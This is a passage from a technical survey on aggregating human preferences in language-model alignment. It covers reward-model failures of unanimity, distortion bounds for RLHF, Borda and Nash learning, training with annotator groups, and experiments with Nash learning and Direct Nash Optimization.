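Now add a near-duplicate of each answer. D and E get copies 0.01 to their left, and F gets a copy, F′, at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer F′ to F. The fit hardly moves, because the new answers mostly repeat the old disputes, and F′ ends up about 0.004 below F. If all the copies are ten times further from their originals, the unanimous comparison is long enough to turn θ, and F′ scores about 0.02 above F. (These positions differ slightly from those in the published proof, which, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out, contains an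 incorrect vector. The error is easy to correct and the theorem stands.)

### Larger models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that using a more flexible reward model does not remove the problem for polynomials of any fixed degree, even with only two features and three annotators.

In this construction, two annotators prefer answers with more of the first feature, and a third prefers answers with more of the second. The only pair they agree on is an answer at the origin and another slightly above and to the right of it, which all three prefer. The remaining answers are arranged so that the second feature falls faster than the first rises. The ideal scores for the disputed pairs then match the negative of the sum of the two features, and there are enough answers that no other polynomial of the permitted degree fits those scores. This formula falls as both features rise, so it scores the answer at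 the origin above the one all three annotators prefer.

The construction needs d(d + 1) + 2 answers for polynomials of degree d, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. For any particular set of answers, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each answer its own score, and unanimity then holds for that set. But the theorem shows that for every fixed degree there is a larger set on which unanimity fails.

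The same paper extends the result to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, for some finite limit on the size of their parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that it also holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture of current language models.

More detailed features can also increase a reward model's error. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides the error that looks avoidable into two parts. The first comes from features that treat different answers as identical, and the second from cycles in the pooled preferences, which no single score can reproduce. More detailed features reduce the first part, but they also expose more cycles by separating answers that used to look the same. In experiments on three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

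### Pairwise majority consistency

Ge and colleagues also test a stronger axiom, pairwise majority consistency. If a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the reward model can produce that ranking, the axiom requires the rule to choose it.

In the two-group example, the ranking is A, B, C. Standard training returns B, A, C even when every score can be set freely, so this failure does not depend on the linear restriction. The three-group example has a cycle, so the axiom does not constrain the result there.

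Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority-vote labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency in the linear setting for almost any non-decreasing loss. But they also prove that no linear rule can be Pareto optimal if it uses only the direction of each majority. When scores don't have to be linear, Copeland's rule meets both requirements.

The proof uses nine answers in four dimensions. Eight of them lie one unit from the origin, one in each direction along each axis. The ninth, which beats all the others by majority vote, is at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). Its score is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always less than the largest absolute weight. One of the eight outer answers has a score equal to that largest absolute weight, so every linear reward model must rank some outer answer above the ninth. For any such outer answer, five annotators could produce the same majorities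 while all preferring the ninth answer to it. These five could be the real annotators, and a rule that uses only majorities has no information to exclude that possibility.

Kemeny's rule also fails Pareto optimality in the linear setting. Its loss is not convex, so the first theorem does not cover it, but Ge and colleagues found a separate counterexample. The bounded loss that imitates Kemeny's rule therefore does not guarantee that a reward model will respect a unanimous preference.

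### A rule that enforces unanimity

To satisfy both axioms, Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (PO), which builds a ranking from the top down.

1. Count how many majority contests each answer wins, which is its Copeland score.
2. List every pair on which all annotators agree. The final ranking must respect all of them.
3. Go through the answers from the highest Copeland score to the lowest. Give first place to the first one that some θ can rank first without breaking any agreement on the list.
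4. Keep that place fixed and fill second place in the same way, then continue down the ranking.

Each check in the third step is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. It searches for a θ that scores the higher-ranked answer in each required pair at least one point above the lower-ranked one. The final θ can also score new answers.

The rule satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency, and monotonicity for the answer in first place. It also puts an answer first whenever more than half the annotators do. It needs only the majority result on each pair and the list of unanimous pairs, which developers could estimate from samples without collecting complete rankings from every annotator.

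These guarantees depend on the assumption that each annotator's preferences are linear in the features. Any annotator's ranking then respects all the unanimous pairs, so at least one acceptable ranking exists. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without this assumption there may be no θ that respects them all, in which case the rule cannot choose even the first-place answer. The rule is also slow, because ranking a thousand answers could require about half a million linear programs, each with every unanimous pair as a constraint.

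The rule can produce the same ranking for each of two sets of annotators but a different one when the sets are combined. Like Copeland's rule, it also ignores the size of each pairwise majority.

### Changing the comparisons instead

Developers choose which answers annotators compare, and Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for linear reward models, better data can solve the problem without a new training method. Their proof requires two idealised conditions. The comparisons must cover every direction in the feature space equally, and the distance between the two answers must be the same in every comparison. If at least two annotators have different directions, any convex, non-decreasing loss with a lower bound and a positive slope at zero is then Pareto optimal. The result covers every possible pair of answers, including pairs outside the data.

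In outline, the proof relies on the fact that, when the data favour no direction, turning θ towards an annotator's direction without changing its length always lowers that annotator's loss. If a fitted θ reversed a comparison on which all the annotators agreed, turning it towards the unanimous direction could bring it closer to every annotator's direction and so lower every loss. The original θ could therefore not have been the best fit.

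Developers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference between two answers by its length before calculating the loss. In the example with one annotator, this turns the fitted direction from almost 0° to about 47°, just past the 45° at which Z overtakes Y. But common directions still dominate after rescaling, so one more comparison in roughly the same direction as X over Y would turn the fitted direction back below 45°.

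Hollender and Kraiczy also give a case in which the directions are perfectly uniform but the lengths vary with direction. The Bradley–Terry loss again reverses a unanimous preference.

Balancing the directions is harder. It may require reweighting existing comparisons or collecting new ones, and an embedding can have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The theorem assumes continuous, perfectly uniform data, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would approximate that closely enough. Uniform coverage could also mean spending much of the annotation budget on differences that rarely occur in practice.

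Standard training can violate pairwise majority consistency even with perfect data. Suppose slightly more than half the annotators have direction (1, 0) and the rest have (0, 1). The fitted direction lies near the diagonal between them, but the axiom requires (1, 0). Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable here, because it would make the model jump from one direction to the other when a single annotator changed sides. A compromise seems better when the groups are nearly equal, so this failure is a weaker objection to standard training than contradicting a unanimous preference.

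### How much it matters

Unanimity becomes rarer as the number of annotators grows. If each of 100 people independently had a 95% chance of preferring x, the chance that all of them preferred it would be less than 1%. Halpern and colleagues accept that unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they study it because every standard voting rule respects it, so a method that fails to respect it ignores the strongest agreement annotators can express.

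A linear reward model can also contradict majorities of 95% or more. If a few annotators in the earlier example preferred F to F′, the data would push the model even less strongly towards the correct order.

Unanimity is much more common when the voters are principles instead of people. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model compares answers according to a list of written principles. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. With only two or three principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, one answer will often be better on all of them. If the reward model then violates Pareto optimality, it scores an answer higher even though that answer is both less helpful and more harmful, which is hard to defend as a compromise. Treating principles as voters in this way assumes that each principle corresponds to a direction in the embedding. Some evidence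 suggests that language models represent many concepts this way, but it is only an approximation.

The known counterexamples involve answers that are close together in the feature space, so the mistaken score gaps are small. The gap of 0.004 between F and F′ would barely affect a policy trained at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.01 it would make F about one and a half times as likely as F′ if the base model produced both equally often. Such an error can matter if the embedding places a safe answer close to a dangerous one.

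Nasipuri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how often such reversals occur. They used data in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for deliberation. In each trial they sampled 500 groups, converted each of the 2,000 statements into 768 features with a standard text encoder, and fitted a linear reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. They compared this model with their own method, which uses a single linear program to look for weights that contradict as few unanimous and majority preferences as possible.

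| Preferences reversed | Bradley–Terry | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority pairs | 22.71% | 1.72% |

The overall error rates imply that all five people agreed on about a quarter of the pairs. The second column shows that most of the reversals were avoidable, since other weights on the same features matched far more of the unanimous preferences. But both methods were scored on the comparisons used to fit them, and the linear program directly targets the errors being counted, so its advantage on new statements could be much smaller.

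A linear layer on a fixed text encoder is also far simpler than the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. Nobody appears to have measured how often those models reverse unanimous preferences, although researchers could make a first estimate using datasets with several labels per pair, such as MultiPref.

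## How much average welfare is lost by learning from comparisons

A ranking shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much. A rule can therefore respect every annotator's ranking and still choose an answer that does people little good. Suppose each annotator gets a benefit, or utility, between 0 and 1 from each answer. The table gives two sets of utilities for the two-group example that produce the same rankings.

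| | Compromise case | Lopsided case |
|---|---|---|
| The 51 who rank A, B, C | A 1, B 0.9, C 0.1 | A 1, B 0.1, C 0.05 |
| The 49 who rank B, C, A | B 1, C 0.9, A 0 | B 0.2, C 0.15, A 0.1 |
| Average utility of A | 0.51 | 0.559 |
| Average utility of B | 0.949 | 0.149 |
| Average utility of C | 0.492 | 0.099 |

In the compromise case, the 51 like B almost as much as A, and the 49 get nothing from A, so B is by far the best answer. In the lopsided case, the 51 care a lot about getting A and the 49 hardly mind which answer they get, so A is best.

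A rule that uses only the rankings must give the same result in both cases, so it can't be right in both. The Borda count chooses B, although A would give 3.75 times as much average utility in the lopsided case. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules choose A, although B would give 1.86 times as much in the compromise case. Randomising reduces the worst-case loss. A model that gives A 61% of the time and B 39% achieves about 72% of the best possible average in either case. But many other sets of utilities also fit the rankings.

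### Distortion

Distortion measures this loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over all the populations a theorem allows. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility. Averaging utilities assumes that one person's gain can be compared with another's, which Arrow's framework rules out.

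Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion as a measure in 2006, for voters who rank the alternatives without error. Even if each voter's utilities must add up to 1, the distortion of any deterministic rule grows at least as fast as the square of the number of alternatives, and that of any randomised rule at least as fast as its square root. The Borda count has infinite distortion. Plurality, which counts only first choices, is about the best deterministic rule by this measure, although few voting theorists recommend it. Because a language model can write an enormous number of different answers, these guarantees are too weak to be useful for alignment.

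Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapted the measure to training on comparisons and obtained much smaller numbers. They make these assumptions:

- Every annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and they may differ from other people's in any way.
- Each annotator chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. They prefer x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where u is their own utility and η, the choice sharpness, is the same for everyone.
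- Developers draw both answers in a comparison independently from one fixed source.
- There is one prompt, the policy can take any form, and the number of annotators is unlimited.

Unlike in RLHF, the Bradley–Terry assumption here describes how one person chooses, and the population is a mixture of many such people.

### What noisy choices reveal

Noise helps because people make more mistakes when they care less. The mistakes then carry information about intensity that a perfect ranking would hide.

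When η = 4.6, an annotator chooses a top-rated answer over a worthless one 99% of the time. In the compromise case, the 51 choose A over B only 61% of the time, because they find the two nearly equal, while the 49 almost always choose B. A wins 32% of the comparisons. In the lopsided case, the 51 almost always choose A and the 49 often choose A by mistake, so A wins 69%. The two populations no longer produce the same data, and both Borda and majority rule now choose the better answer in each case.

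Sharper choices remove this advantage. At η = 50 almost nobody makes a mistake, A beats B by about 51 to 49 in both cases, and the rules go wrong again. This is why all the bounds below get worse as annotators become more accurate.

Comparisons undercount strong preferences relative to mild ones because the logistic curve flattens as the difference in utility grows. At η = 4.6, a utility gap of 0.5 raises the chance of choosing the better answer from 50% to 91%, and doubling the gap adds only another 8 percentage points. If the chance rose linearly with the difference in utility, the average result of a contest would give the average difference in utility exactly, and noise would solve the problem completely.

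### A loss that no rule can avoid

Halpern and colleagues note that unless the curve is straight, two populations with different average utilities can produce identical comparisons, even with only two answers. For example, suppose that 45.5% of people value answer X at 1 and Y at 0, while the other 54.5% value Y at 0.5 and X at 0. With η = 4.6, the X supporters choose X 99% of the time and the Y supporters choose Y 91% of the time. Y has more supporters, but they choose against their preference more often, so X wins half of the comparisons. X's average utility is 0.45 and Y's is 0.27. Swapping X and Y gives a second population that produces the same comparisons, but in which Y has the higher average utility.

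When there are only two answers, a rule can pick one at random and lose little average welfare, so Gölz and colleagues use an example with many answers. One group values answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other group values X at 0 and every other answer slightly. The groups are balanced so that every answer wins half of its comparisons against every other. The data therefore contain no information about which answer is X, and with a thousand answers, a rule can do no better than choosing at random, which gives X one time in a thousand.

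As the second group's utilities shrink towards zero, the loss approaches

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This distortion is close to η/2 when η is large. No rule can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per annotator, however many annotators there are. If each annotator makes two or more comparisons, the proof covers only rules that rarely choose an answer that loses to every other answer, because another rule might do better by using the pattern in one annotator's choices.

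D is about 2.34 at η = 4.6, but the ratio can mislead. It comes close to 2.34 when, for instance, 2.3% of people value X at 1 and everyone else values the other answers at 0.01. The average utilities are then about 0.023 and 0.010, and few people have much at stake. In the version where the second group's utilities are 0.5, the ratio is only 1.67 but the loss is 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, see this as a weakness of the framework, which assumes that people choose by differences in utility but measures the outcome by a ratio.

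### Rules that come close to the limit

Nash learning, which trains a policy to hold its own in annotators' comparisons against any rival policy, achieves exactly D. The proof by Gölz and colleagues is short. Write U(x) for the average utility of x, and s for σ(η) − 1/2, the amount by which the chance of choosing a top-rated answer over a worthless one exceeds one half. For any two answers,

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ s · (D · U(x) − U(y))

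The inequality can be proved for one annotator from the curve that plots their chance of choosing x against the difference in utility. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is s · D, and its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1 is s. If x is better by some amount, the chance exceeds one half by at most s · D times that amount. If x is worse, the chance falls short of one half by at least s times the amount. The inequality holds in both cases because D is at least 1 and utilities are never negative. Averaging over annotators gives the result for the population.

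The same inequality holds for two policies. Let x be the Nash policy and y the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival, so the left-hand side can't be negative. This gives the guarantee that D · U(Nash) ≥ U(best).

RLHF without a KL penalty puts all its probability on the Borda winner, and Borda does somewhat worse. The Borda winner has to do well against the other answers as a group rather than against the best answer directly, so Gölz and colleagues had to use the inequality twice. This gave an upper bound on distortion of D², or roughly η²/4. They also found populations in which the distortion is close to η when η is large.

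Alipour and Goyal closed most of this gap with an upper bound of 2D, which is about η. They show that the Borda winner has at least 1/(2D) of the best answer's average utility. If the other answers have at least half the average utility of the best one, the Borda winner's utility can't be much lower than theirs, because it wins at least half of its comparisons with them. If they have less than half, the best answer beats them by a clear margin, and the Borda winner must do at least as well against them to come first. Alipour and Goyal assume that annotators' choices come from noisy rankings, but the proof carries over to comparisons between independently drawn answers.

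The table translates the bounds into rates of choice. For Borda it gives whichever of D² and 2D is smaller.

| How often annotators choose a top-rated answer over a worthless one | η | Best possible guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 6.92 |

Without a limit on how far the model may move, Borda's worst case is at most about twice as bad as the best that any rule can guarantee from single comparisons. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound of 2D for Copeland's rule, so there is little reason to prefer one to the other on average welfare. They also show that any rule picking a single winner from majorities rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5η/8 when η is large. Nash learning does better partly because it can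 randomise.

Random dictatorship, which gives the favourite answer of a randomly drawn annotator, does much worse. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size. Each group values its own niche answer at 1, an answer common to all groups at 0.9 and everything else at 0. If people choose almost without error, random dictatorship nearly always gives a niche answer, which only a tenth of the population values. Average utility is then about 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the common answer. The ratio between the two grows in proportion to the number of groups, so no single bound on it holds for every number of answers.

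### When the model must stay close to the base model

Gölz and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence, and show that every policy trained with a penalty τ is also optimal under some limit. They compare the policy each method produces with the best policy the limit allows. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of D for any base model, limit and source of comparisons. RLHF and DPO give the same policy in this setting, and their distortion can grow exponentially in η.

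The failure occurs when annotators mostly compare answers that the model will hardly ever give. Suppose 96% of people value answer H at 1, F at 0.22 and G at 0, and the other 4% value G at 1 and both H and F at 0. H appears in the comparisons a thousand times as often as F or G. The base model gives F and G equally often, and gives H so rarely that the limit keeps its probability negligible even after training.

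The trained model must in effect choose between F, with an average utility of 0.21, and G, with 0.04. At η = 4.6, annotators choose F over G 70% of the time. But these direct comparisons are very rare, so the rewards depend almost entirely on comparisons with H. F beats H 4.6% of the time and G beats it 4.9% of the time, because the few people who want G want it strongly. G therefore gets the higher reward, and RLHF moves the model towards an answer with a fifth of F's average utility. At η = 10, a similar population with only 0.016% of people in the minority gives a loss factor of more than 600. Nash learning avoids this because it compares each policy with the other policies that the limit allows, and those policies produce F or G.

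The loss can be greater if developers don't draw the two answers in each comparison independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF then has no finite bound for any η. They point out that this result is relevant to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users choose between answers from two anonymous models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by Bradley–Terry scores and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. In the worst case, the top model could be far less useful on average than one ranked below it.

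### The reply: how far the comparisons differ from the base model

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao) argues that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch rather than from RLHF itself. Nika Haghtalab also co-wrote the earlier paper. Unlike that paper, the later one studies RLHF with clipped rewards, meaning that scores cannot exceed a fixed size. It also measures the mismatch differently, by a number B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the base model.

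In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion of RLHF is then of order η · B, apart from logarithmic factors. If the comparisons and the base model's answers have the same distribution, the distortion is of order η, the best order any method can achieve. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open. The result doesn't show that RLHF matches Nash learning, because the constant multiplying η may be larger than one half.

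How reassuring this is depends on where the comparisons come from. Developers meet the condition if the base model writes both answers in every comparison, but they may be far from meeting it if they reuse a public dataset of other models' answers. If no answer is more than a hundred times as common in one source as in the other, B is about 4.6. But the probability of a whole answer is the product of hundreds of word probabilities, so another model's answer can easily be e^60 times less likely under the base model, which would make B at least 60. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. For complete texts, mismatches that look extreme may be common, though many will reflect wording rather than anything users value.

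The bounds therefore support standard training on fresh comparisons of the model's own answers, but much less so training on old or borrowed comparisons with a weak penalty.

### Linear preferences without noise

All these guarantees depend on noise of a particular form. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, assume that people report their true rankings, without noise, and get finite bounds by restricting the utilities. As in the last section, each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's d features. All features and weights are non-negative. Each answer's features add up to 1, as do each annotator's weights. The answers must also be varied enough that, for each annotator, some mixture of them has features equal to that annotator's weights.

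The resulting bounds depend on the number of features, d, not the number of answers, so adding a duplicate answer does not weaken them. The best randomised rule has a distortion of order √d. The best rule that picks a single answer has a distortion between order d² and order d³.

A simple rule achieves d³. It first selects, for each feature, the answer with the most of that feature, and then holds a plurality vote among the selected answers.

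1. An annotator's d weights add up to 1, so at least one weight is 1/d or more.
2. By the assumption about variety, the answer selected for that feature contains at least 1/d of it. The annotator's favourite among the selected answers is therefore worth at least 1/d² to them.
3. There are at most d selected answers, so the winner is the favourite of at least a fraction 1/d of the annotators.
4. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/d³, and no answer can average more than 1.

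These guarantees are weak for real reward models. The text encoder in the last section produced 768 features, so √d is about 28 and d² is about 590,000. The theory also leaves out the constant factors. The bounds are more informative when a few features, such as length, caution and directness, account for most of the disagreement. Ge and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the choice with the lowest worst-case loss for a particular set of answers and rankings, and that loss may be far lower than the general bound.

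### Asking annotators for more

One way past these limits is to collect more than one choice from each person. Developers need this extra data even more if they care about how utility is distributed as well as its average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. The averages are equal, but a more egalitarian objective, such as Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, would rank the first answer higher.

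One comparison per annotator is not enough for such an objective because it can't distinguish general indifference from a split between opposed camps, as with the 51 to 49 vote at the start. Halpern and colleagues report that this has been proved even for linear utilities, by Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) with Bradley–Terry choices and by Luise Ge and colleagues (2026) with error-free choices. Both papers also found that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole distribution of preference types in the population, which would let developers optimise any welfare objective.

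Without further assumptions, a second comparison from each annotator can show that people are divided over X, but not whether its supporters or its opponents feel more strongly. Suppose 45.5% of people value X at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and all others at 0.5. Each annotator compares X with one answer and then with another. At η = 4.6, 45% of them choose X both times, compared with 25% if everybody were indifferent. But a population with the intensities reversed would also give 45%. A third comparison can distinguish the two populations, and so can further assumptions, such as utilities that are linear in varied features.

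Choosing the best of three answers gives more information than choosing the better of two. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2026) proved that such questions identify people's utilities almost completely, again under structural conditions, a result Halpern and colleagues also describe. In the same example, suppose each annotator sees X and two other answers and chooses with probability proportional to e^(ηu). X wins 47.2% of the time if its supporters feel more strongly and 45.6% if its opponents do. Asking each person one such question can therefore distinguish two populations that one pairwise comparison per person could not, however many people were asked. But because the difference is so small, developers would need thousands of responses on the same three answers, and real datasets spread their comparisons over many prompts.

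Developers can also record response times, which can show how strongly a person prefers an answer without asking them anything extra. Halpern and colleagues cite two papers on this by Echenique, Fallah and co-authors (2026). If people decide faster when the difference matters more to them, a quick choice and a slow one should not count equally. For language models, response times need careful correction because long answers, an unfamiliar topic or a break can also lengthen them.

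### Knowing who the annotators are

Most training data pool people's labels without regard to who gave them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reports one drawback of this, found by Shirali and colleagues (2025). Training on pooled labels differs from using the average of people's individual choice probabilities by a term that depends on how widely their preferences vary. Developers could estimate that variation if the dataset recorded which labels came from the same person.

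Identity helps even more if the model can give different people different answers. In the two-group example, if the model knows which group a user belongs to and gives A to the 51 and B to the 49, average utility is 1 in the compromise case and 0.608 in the lopsided case. In each case, this is higher than any single answer achieves. Beyond group membership, the model needs to know only each group's favourite, not how strongly the group prefers it.

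Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, turn this into a training method for groups that may overlap, such as age groups and parents. The method keeps one policy per group, gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies for their groups, and updates those policies after each comparison. With one comparison per person, it eventually guarantees every group a distortion of at most D relative to the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is larger when the smallest group is very small. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If membership is unrelated to preferences, the guarantee can't be better than D.

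They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison for each person in the training data. They then measured the distortion for each of six overlapping groups, including the whole population, and took the highest.

| Method | Highest distortion in any group |
|---|---|
| Separate policies mixed by group | 1.08 |
| All four coffees equally often, without training | 1.12 |
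| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised average utility in the whole population but lowered it in several groups, so by this measure it did worse than no training. In a second test, with model-generated ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the untrained policy did worst, scoring 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the method with separate policies. Two of the six answers were factually wrong, and training made them less common.

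The simulated annotators in these tests always chose the item they had rated higher, with ties broken at random. This corresponds to infinite η, where D gives no guarantee, yet every trained policy stayed well below 1.5. The tests involved only four coffees or six answers and tightly limited how far the policy could move, so large welfare losses were unlikely. The results still suggest that the populations behind the worst-case bounds are unusual, and that the bounds are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how much welfare a particular model will lose.

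## Nash learning: combining preferences without a single score

In the three-group example, every annotator has a consistent ranking, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Any reward model must contradict at least one of these majorities. The Borda order that standard training produces (B, A, C) contradicts two.

Nash learning uses pairwise preferences directly instead of converting them into a single score, and aims to find a policy that no other policy beats.

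### Maximal lotteries

The majority margin of x over y is the share of annotators who prefer x minus the share who prefer y:

M(x, y) = P(x ≻ y) − P(y ≻ x)

In the three-group example, the margins are 0.30 for A over B, 0.50 for B over C and 0.20 for C over A. A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability, chosen so that an answer drawn with those probabilities has an expected margin of at least zero against every fixed answer. The same then holds against every mixture of answers, because the margin against a mixture is a weighted average of the margins against the answers in it.

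The example works like rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. The lottery must break even against each answer:

- against A: 0.20 · p(C) − 0.30 · p(B) = 0
- against B: 0.30 · p(A) − 0.50 · p(C) = 0
- against C: 0.50 · p(B) − 0.20 · p(A) = 0

The solution is a lottery that picks A with probability 50%, B with 20% and C with 30%. Against A, for instance, the lottery gains 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 when it draws C and loses 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 when it draws B, so the two tie. No lottery can beat every lottery, because it would have to beat itself.

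The lottery gives B, the Borda winner, least often. B's large win over C counts in full toward its Borda score. In the lottery, that win means a large majority would prefer B whenever the model gives C, so the model must often give A, which beats B, to offset this. If the model always gave B, 65% of annotators would prefer A.

In the two-group example A beats both rivals, so the lottery gives A every time.

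### The same game between policies

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a training method. The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. With enough data and a flexible enough model, that estimate does not depend on which other answers annotators compared, whereas a Borda score does.

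Two policies then play a game. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer:

P(π ≻ π′) = average of P(y ≻ y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

The two payoffs always add up to 1. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. Because the rules are the same for both players, both can use the same policy at equilibrium, and that policy wins at least half the time against any other.

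*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this policy is a maximal lottery for a fixed prompt and a finite set of answers. This is because P(x ≻ y) equals one half plus half the margin, so the two games have the same best strategies. The result also holds when some annotators are indifferent, provided they then choose at random.

In practice developers add a KL penalty for each player, as in RLHF:

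P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_base) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_base)

Munos and colleagues prove that this version has exactly one equilibrium. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, writes it as a fixed point:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ)

This is the RLHF formula, except that the reward is the chance that y beats an answer from the policy being trained, so the reward changes as the policy changes.

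The Condorcet winner is sure to be the most frequent output only when the penalty is weak. In the two-group example with a uniform base model, the equilibrium at τ = 0.01 gives A, the Condorcet winner, 73% of the time and B 27%. At τ = 0.1 it gives B 50% of the time and A 46%, because the penalty keeps C's probability at about 3%, and B's unanimous win over C then outweighs its narrow loss to A.

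### Reaching the equilibrium

Training a model against its latest version never settles in the three-group example if each new version is a full best reply to the last, because A is the best reply to B, C is the best reply to A, and B is the best reply to C. If each new version is instead the best reply to an equal mixture of all the past ones, that mixture approaches the equilibrium, but developers would have to store many copies of a large model.

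Munos and colleagues avoid this with the Nash-MD algorithm. At each step, it blends the current policy with the base model to form the opponent, then creates the new policy by shifting the blend's probability toward answers that beat the opponent more often. They prove that the latest policy itself converges. After T exact steps on one prompt, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). This guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after about 8,000 steps at τ = 0.1, and after about 800,000 at τ = 0.01. For language models, they replace the exact steps with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is the preference model's output when comparing the policy's answer with the opponent's.

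Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, is closer to DPO. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt its practical version independently. Each round in their main runs goes as follows:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt. GPT-4o, a stronger model, supplies a sixth.
2. GPT-4o scores all six answers from 0 to 6 against a written rubric.
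3. Every answer with a score of at least 5 becomes a winner, and each answer at least two points below it becomes a loser paired with it. A one-point gap is enough when the model's own answer beats GPT-4o's, since GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly.
4. The researchers add some pairs from earlier rounds and train on everything with the DPO loss, using the current model as the base.
5. The updated model starts the next round with new prompts.

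In the theoretical version, an answer's reward is its expected win rate against the current model's output. The practical version uses rubric scores in place of those win rates and keeps only pairs of answers with a wide score gap, which makes the theoretical loss nearly the same as DPO's. Tsai and colleagues point out that the convergence guarantee does not apply to the practical procedure.

### Experiments

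*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reports the most direct test of the voting rule. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons in each experiment. When three of five people ranked blue first but Borda favoured red, RLHF produced red almost every time and self-play produced blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, RLHF switched to blue and self-play still produced blue. When preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green even though the preferences didn't favour it. These results match the theory, but the task had at most three possible answers, and the researchers supplied the exact preference shares instead of learning them.

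Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. Their best variant beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. The other five variants differed only in how much of the base model was mixed into the opponent. One won 56% of the time, two were about level with the baseline and two lost to it. A policy trained only against the fixed base model won 15% of the time. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with RLHF is unfair, because the two methods relied on different learned models and neither was carefully tuned.

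Tsai and colleagues compared their three-round version with DPO trained once on an existing dataset. The table gives win rates against GPT-4o on 805 prompts, as judged by GPT-4o and adjusted for answer length.

| Model | Before training | DPO | Direct Nash Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 7.1% | 18.4% |

Several things besides the Nash objective could explain these gains. DPO learned from answers by older models, while the Nash runs also learned from GPT-4o's answers. In separate tests, removing those answers was one of three changes that each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. GPT-4o also scored the training answers and judged the results. Mistral's answers grew to more than five times their original length, and the length adjustment may not fully correct for this. Each result comes from a single run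 in 2024.

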